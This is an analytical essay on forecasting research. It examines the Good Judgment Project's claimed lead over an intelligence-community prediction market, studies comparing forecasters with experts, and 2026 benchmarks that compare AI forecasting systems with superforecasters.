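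The flawed scoring rule, which can reward overstating the chance that a question closes early, would have favoured GJP's polls. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows that the rule can also reward extremizing that makes forecasts less accurate. Suppose an event has a 60 percent chance of happening in the first half of the time a question is open and no chance afterwards. Raising the early forecast from 60 to 75 percent would improve the expected score by 11 percent under the flawed rule but worsen it by 9 percent under a sound one.

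Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had pointed out the flaw to IARPA during ACE, but that other participants had voted against fixing it. Sempere and Lawsen concluded that GJP would still have beaten its rivals in the tournament if it had gained 10 to 20 percent this way. Against the ICPM, a correction of that size would cut the 34.7 percent lead to between 22 and 28 percent. They guess that the real effect was small. The early forecasts in the experiment by Dana and colleagues offer some support, because market prices were also too high in the first half of the time a question was open. Events that the market priced at 41 to 50 percent happened only about a quarter of the time, although its traders had nothing to gain from overstating the odds.

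## What the result says about experts, and its use in arguments about AI forecasting

People who cite the 30 percent figure usually use it to argue that good amateurs forecast better than experts. The ICPM result could support this only if the market's prices reflected what expert analysts think. Christian Ruhl doubted that they did, and argued in a comment on Arb's review that the comparison was weak evidence about experts in either direction. Gavin Leech of Arb agreed, and said that Arb was only "resetting the table", because others had treated the result as strong evidence against experts.

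### Whether the market stood for expert analysts

Stastny and Lehner (2018) reported in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* that only several hundred people used the ICPM regularly. These users picked their own questions, so they may have forecast outside their specialties, as Ruhl feared. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, suggested the opposite bias, because analysts who join a forecasting market probably like quantifying things and may be better at it than their colleagues. ICPM users could also choose when to forecast and when to update, whereas analysts who write reports usually work on topics that managers assign, on a policymaker's timetable.

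Stastny and Lehner compared the market with 41 of those reports, published between October 2012 and May 2014. Each report gave the consensus of several analysts from several agencies who were among the most expert on its topic. Stastny and Lehner drew 99 forecasts from the reports, and the ICPM's administrators posted them as questions.

The difficulty was that the reports seldom gave numbers. In the paper's fictional example, analysts write that they have "moderate confidence" that a country will be more at risk of internal violence and "cannot rule out" that one group will confront another's militia. The matching market question is whether a clash between the two will kill at least 100 people within a week before a certain date. Five experienced analysts who did not use the market read the reports and estimated the probability each implied. They often disagreed, and on 22 of the 83 questions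 with more than one reader, their estimates were at least 50 percentage points apart.

The market was more accurate than the reports. Its probabilities were on average 0.302 away from the truth, while the reports' were 0.416 away. If this held generally, a forecaster who beat the market would probably have beaten the reports too, and the usual claim about analysts would have stronger support than the study of the market alone can give it.

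News that arrived after publication explains little of the market's lead over the reports. The market had fresher information, since the questions opened between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out, but its lead shrank as the delay grew, from 0.170 for delays of up to 35 days to 0.017 for delays of more than 50. When the readers adjusted their estimates for later events, the reports' error fell only to 0.394.

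Mandel reanalysed the same data and looked at the five readers' own forecasts, which Stastny and Lehner had not compared with the market. The readers had given these forecasts before opening each report and again at the end.

| Forecast | Brier score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts, before reading | 0.194 |
| Reports, as the readers understood them | 0.252 |
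| Reports, adjusted for later events | 0.238 |
| Readers' own forecasts, after reading | 0.150 |

(The scale must be the one from 0 to 1. An average error of 0.416 implies an average squared error of at least 0.17, or 0.35 on ACE's doubled scale, which is already more than 0.252.)

Five analysts working alone had roughly tied with the market, so its lead over the reports was poor evidence for the wisdom of crowds. Mandel also doubted that the 0.252 measured the reports at all. Readers who have just written down their own opinion may let it influence what they think a report implies. Their opinions and readings correlated at 0.52, and the readers whose forecasts were more accurate also made the reports look more accurate.

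Some of that correlation would exist without any bias, because two forecasts of the same event should both be high when the event is likely. Stastny and Lehner had used a check that largely avoids this problem. For each question, they took the readers' average interpretation and checked whether each reader's opinion and interpretation fell on the same side of it. The two did so 61 percent of the time, when about 50 percent would be expected without bias. The readers' opinions were also more accurate than their interpretations, so any influence of opinion on interpretation should have made the reports look more accurate. A more likely problem is that nobody can reliably turn "cannot rule out" into a number. That is partly a fault of the method and partly of the reports, since policymakers have to interpret the same words.

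Mandel's other figure, the 0.150 after reading, would mean that individual analysts who had read a report did somewhat better than the market, though the difference was not statistically significant. The figure looks unreliable because Mandel gives those scores a standard deviation of 0.355, and the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.150 is 0.357. To produce that spread, the readers would have had to end up almost certain about nearly every question. Yet Stastny and Lehner describe ordinary revisions, including one from 60 to 25 percent, and count 113 forecasts that improved against 91 that got worse. There may be an error in the data. The 0.194 does not have this problem, and Mandel's main point depends only on it.

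In 37 cases, a reader's forecast moved away from what the report seemed to predict, and 32 of those moves were improvements. Stastny and Lehner took this as a sign that the analysis in a report can be useful even when its forecast is wrong.

None of these forecasters did well in absolute terms. Going by the paper's calibration figures, only about 18 of the 99 events happened. Someone who answered 18 percent to every question would have scored about 0.15 and beaten the market. Nobody knew that rate beforehand, but the probabilities from both the market and the reports were too high on average. Events with a market probability of around 70 percent happened 27 percent of the time.

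The market's score of 0.188 becomes 0.376 on ACE's scale, far worse than the 0.23 it scored in Goldstein's study. Stastny and Lehner thought their questions were unusually hard, and they used prices from early in the period when each question was open. The two sets of questions differ so much that a percentage lead on one cannot be applied to the other.

Mandel proposed a cleaner trial. Individual analysts or small teams would forecast in their usual way, and the ICPM would run the same questions. In one version, the analysts would use the seven verbal probabilities approved by the intelligence community, and researchers would ask analysts or readers which numbers best match them. In another, the analysts would give numbers from the start. Comparing the versions would show how much accuracy is lost by using words, which was unclear because the readers disagreed.

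### Forecasters and experts in other fields

Arb reviewed the few studies it could find that compared forecasters with experts. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. In others, the experts had goals besides accuracy or were too few to form a good crowd. Only an unpublished extension of a study by Sell and colleagues compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters were about 3 percent better.

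Arb was 99 percent confident that forecasters beat the general public, 95 percent confident that they beat simple models, and 85 percent confident in its reading of the ICPM study. It was only 33 percent confident that becoming a top forecaster is fairly easy, meaning that an expert with basic training who is willing to forecast regularly could match the best.

Leech and Yagudin also went back to Tetlock's earlier research. The "dilettantes" in its main experiment were experts with doctorates forecasting outside their own area. Undergraduates did far worse than both the dilettantes and the experts forecasting within their area. The research therefore provides some evidence about the value of narrow specialisation but very little about amateurs, although many people remember it as showing that generalists match experts.

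Stephen Clare commented that the superiority of generalist forecasters had become "too much of a community shibboleth". Warren Hatch of Good Judgment replied that most of the studies Arb cited did not include superforecasters, and that there was no need to choose between superforecasters and experts because combining the two gives the best results.

A later tournament offers some support for Hatch's advice. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts to forecast threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts made a much larger difference, improving on individual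 performance by about 1 standard deviation.

The same results support Arb's confidence about the public, whose forecasts were 1.82 standard deviations below those of the median participant. They give less support to its confidence about simple models, because individual forecasters beat neither a rule that predicted no change nor one that extended the current trend. The median forecast may have beaten the first rule but did not beat the second. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules.

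### The claim in arguments about AI

Daniel Kokotajlo cited the ICPM result in his 2019 post for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. He quoted Tetlock's "25 or 30 percent" as one of the Good Judgment Project's key results and made clear that this was the margin over a prediction market. He wanted to learn how to forecast AI, and the main lesson he drew was to rely much more on the "outside view", which means starting from how often similar things have happened before.

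Kokotajlo argued that the research applied to AI because geopolitical questions are varied, and people who did well on some tended to do well on others, which suggested a general skill. He acknowledged that the questions looked a few years ahead at most, so the research did not directly show whether anyone could predict the development of advanced AI, or whether the outside view would help. The 30 percent figure adds little to his argument, because the correlation across questions and GJP's training experiments would support it equally well if the analysts had won.

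*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also cites the tournament to argue for regular contests on AI milestones six to 24 months away. It relies on a more modest finding, that scoring forecasts identifies people and methods that do better than a baseline. That finding does not depend on who beat the intelligence analysts. The proposed contests would test both experts and superforecasters.

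Arb and Kokotajlo drew nearly opposite lessons about whom to ask. Arb suggested recruiting machine-learning practitioners who are keen on forecasting, because predicting what larger models will be able to do takes some understanding of how they work. The project would still select people by their results. Involving researchers might also make their colleagues less hostile to forecasting. Arb gave only a 40 percent probability to the underlying idea that expertise helps more in complex fields like this one.

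On AI, the experts in the 2022 tournament did do better. The institute reports the probability that each group gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions across many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
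| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts thought the Olympiad result almost four times as likely as the superforecasters did, but their Brier score would be only about 13 percent better. If the forecasts are scored as answers to a yes-or-no question on ACE's scale, the superforecasters' 2.3 percent gets 1.91 and the experts' 8.6 percent gets 1.67. Both scores are terrible, and anyone relying on either group would have been unprepared.

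The experts' lead may also come partly from optimism about technology. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters on climate questions, where that optimism made them less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. The four AI outcomes all depended on rapid progress in the same technology, so they amount to fewer than four independent tests.

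Some other evidence supports Arb's advice. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt that tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. Machine-learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first. By the second year the researchers' forecasts had improved, while the superforecasters' were still too low. This suggests that expertise helps people improve their forecasts after a surprise, even if it does not let them predict the first one.

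Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. His example is a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. AI has since solved one. A record of beating analysts on elections and missile tests would have been a poor reason to trust that forecast.

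Accuracy on short-range questions does not settle arguments about the dangers of AI. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks, with similar records among those who thought catastrophe likely and those who thought it remote.

### AI systems against superforecasters

By 2026 superforecasters had become the standard for judging AI forecasting systems. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) had already reported results statistically indistinguishable from theirs on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark for AI forecasts. In early July 2026 Alexander published *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The institute followed with *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google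 DeepMind had matched them. An earlier institute post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had projected parity for November.

"Indistinguishable" here means that a statistical test did not find a difference. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, so a gap as large as the observed one would not be unusual if there were no real difference in accuracy. For the xAI and DeepMind systems the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16, which makes a real deficit more plausible. The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

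Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, working largely alone and with little updating. The newer AI systems answered entirely different questions. The institute adjusts the scores by estimating how hard one set of questions was relative to the other, but it acknowledges that this becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

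Good Judgment also suspected that some AI systems were copying prediction market prices. Part of the benchmark uses questions from these markets and shows the systems the current price. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked the 527 forecasters on the benchmark as of 11 August and found none that demonstrably beat the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. If neither can be shown to beat a price that anyone could copy, a tie between them on these questions is weak evidence that they are equally skilled.

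The comparison favours the humans in one way. A reader commenting on an earlier Forecasting Research Institute announcement pointed out that it set a single model against the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters, so only the humans benefited from aggregation. This applies less to Cassi, whose system combines several models.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the old baseline by having people and AI systems compete on current questions. In the second quarter of 2025, its ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 20 points per question. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reported a lead of 1.25 points in spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a lead of 0.26 that summer. Neither 2026 lead was statistically significant. Good Judgment's remark in July that the professionals had won every season "by a large margin" is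 therefore out of date, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot that summer.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot led the summer contest on 20 August and that AI systems later took the top two places. De Neufville, a forecaster, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks they are close. He works with an AI forecasting company, and Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so both have a commercial interest in how people and machines compare.

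*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, finds that statistical noise or leakage could still explain each of the parity claims. Leakage happens when a system tested on past events can find the answers online. One system scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111, but on questions that had already closed. Leakage is less of a concern in the Metaculus contests because their questions are about future events.

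In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch asked the leading AI companies for a contest with the same questions, start time, information and scoring rules. Goldstein's study of the ICPM meets some of these conditions better than ForecastBench does.

| Condition | ICPM study | ForecastBench, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Same questions | Yes, 139 of them | No overlap with the newer systems |
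| Same start time | Both sides forecast in the same months | Superforecasters forecast in 2024 |
| Same information | Only the analysts had classified material | Forecasts date from different years |
| Same scoring rules | One final measure, but different rules for participants | One measure, adjusted for difficulty |

People find the ICPM study's result interesting because the amateurs won even though the unequal information should have handicapped them. A formula that the analysts did not have helped the amateurs, and the difference in rules may have helped them too.

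Hatch also objected to Alexander's description of Metaculus's professionals as "top professional superforecasters". He said the term refers to a team-based process that combines the forecasts of people who have qualified for it, not simply to anyone who is good at forecasting. By that definition, the ICPM study did not test superforecasting either, because thousands of the volunteers behind the winning forecasts had never qualified.
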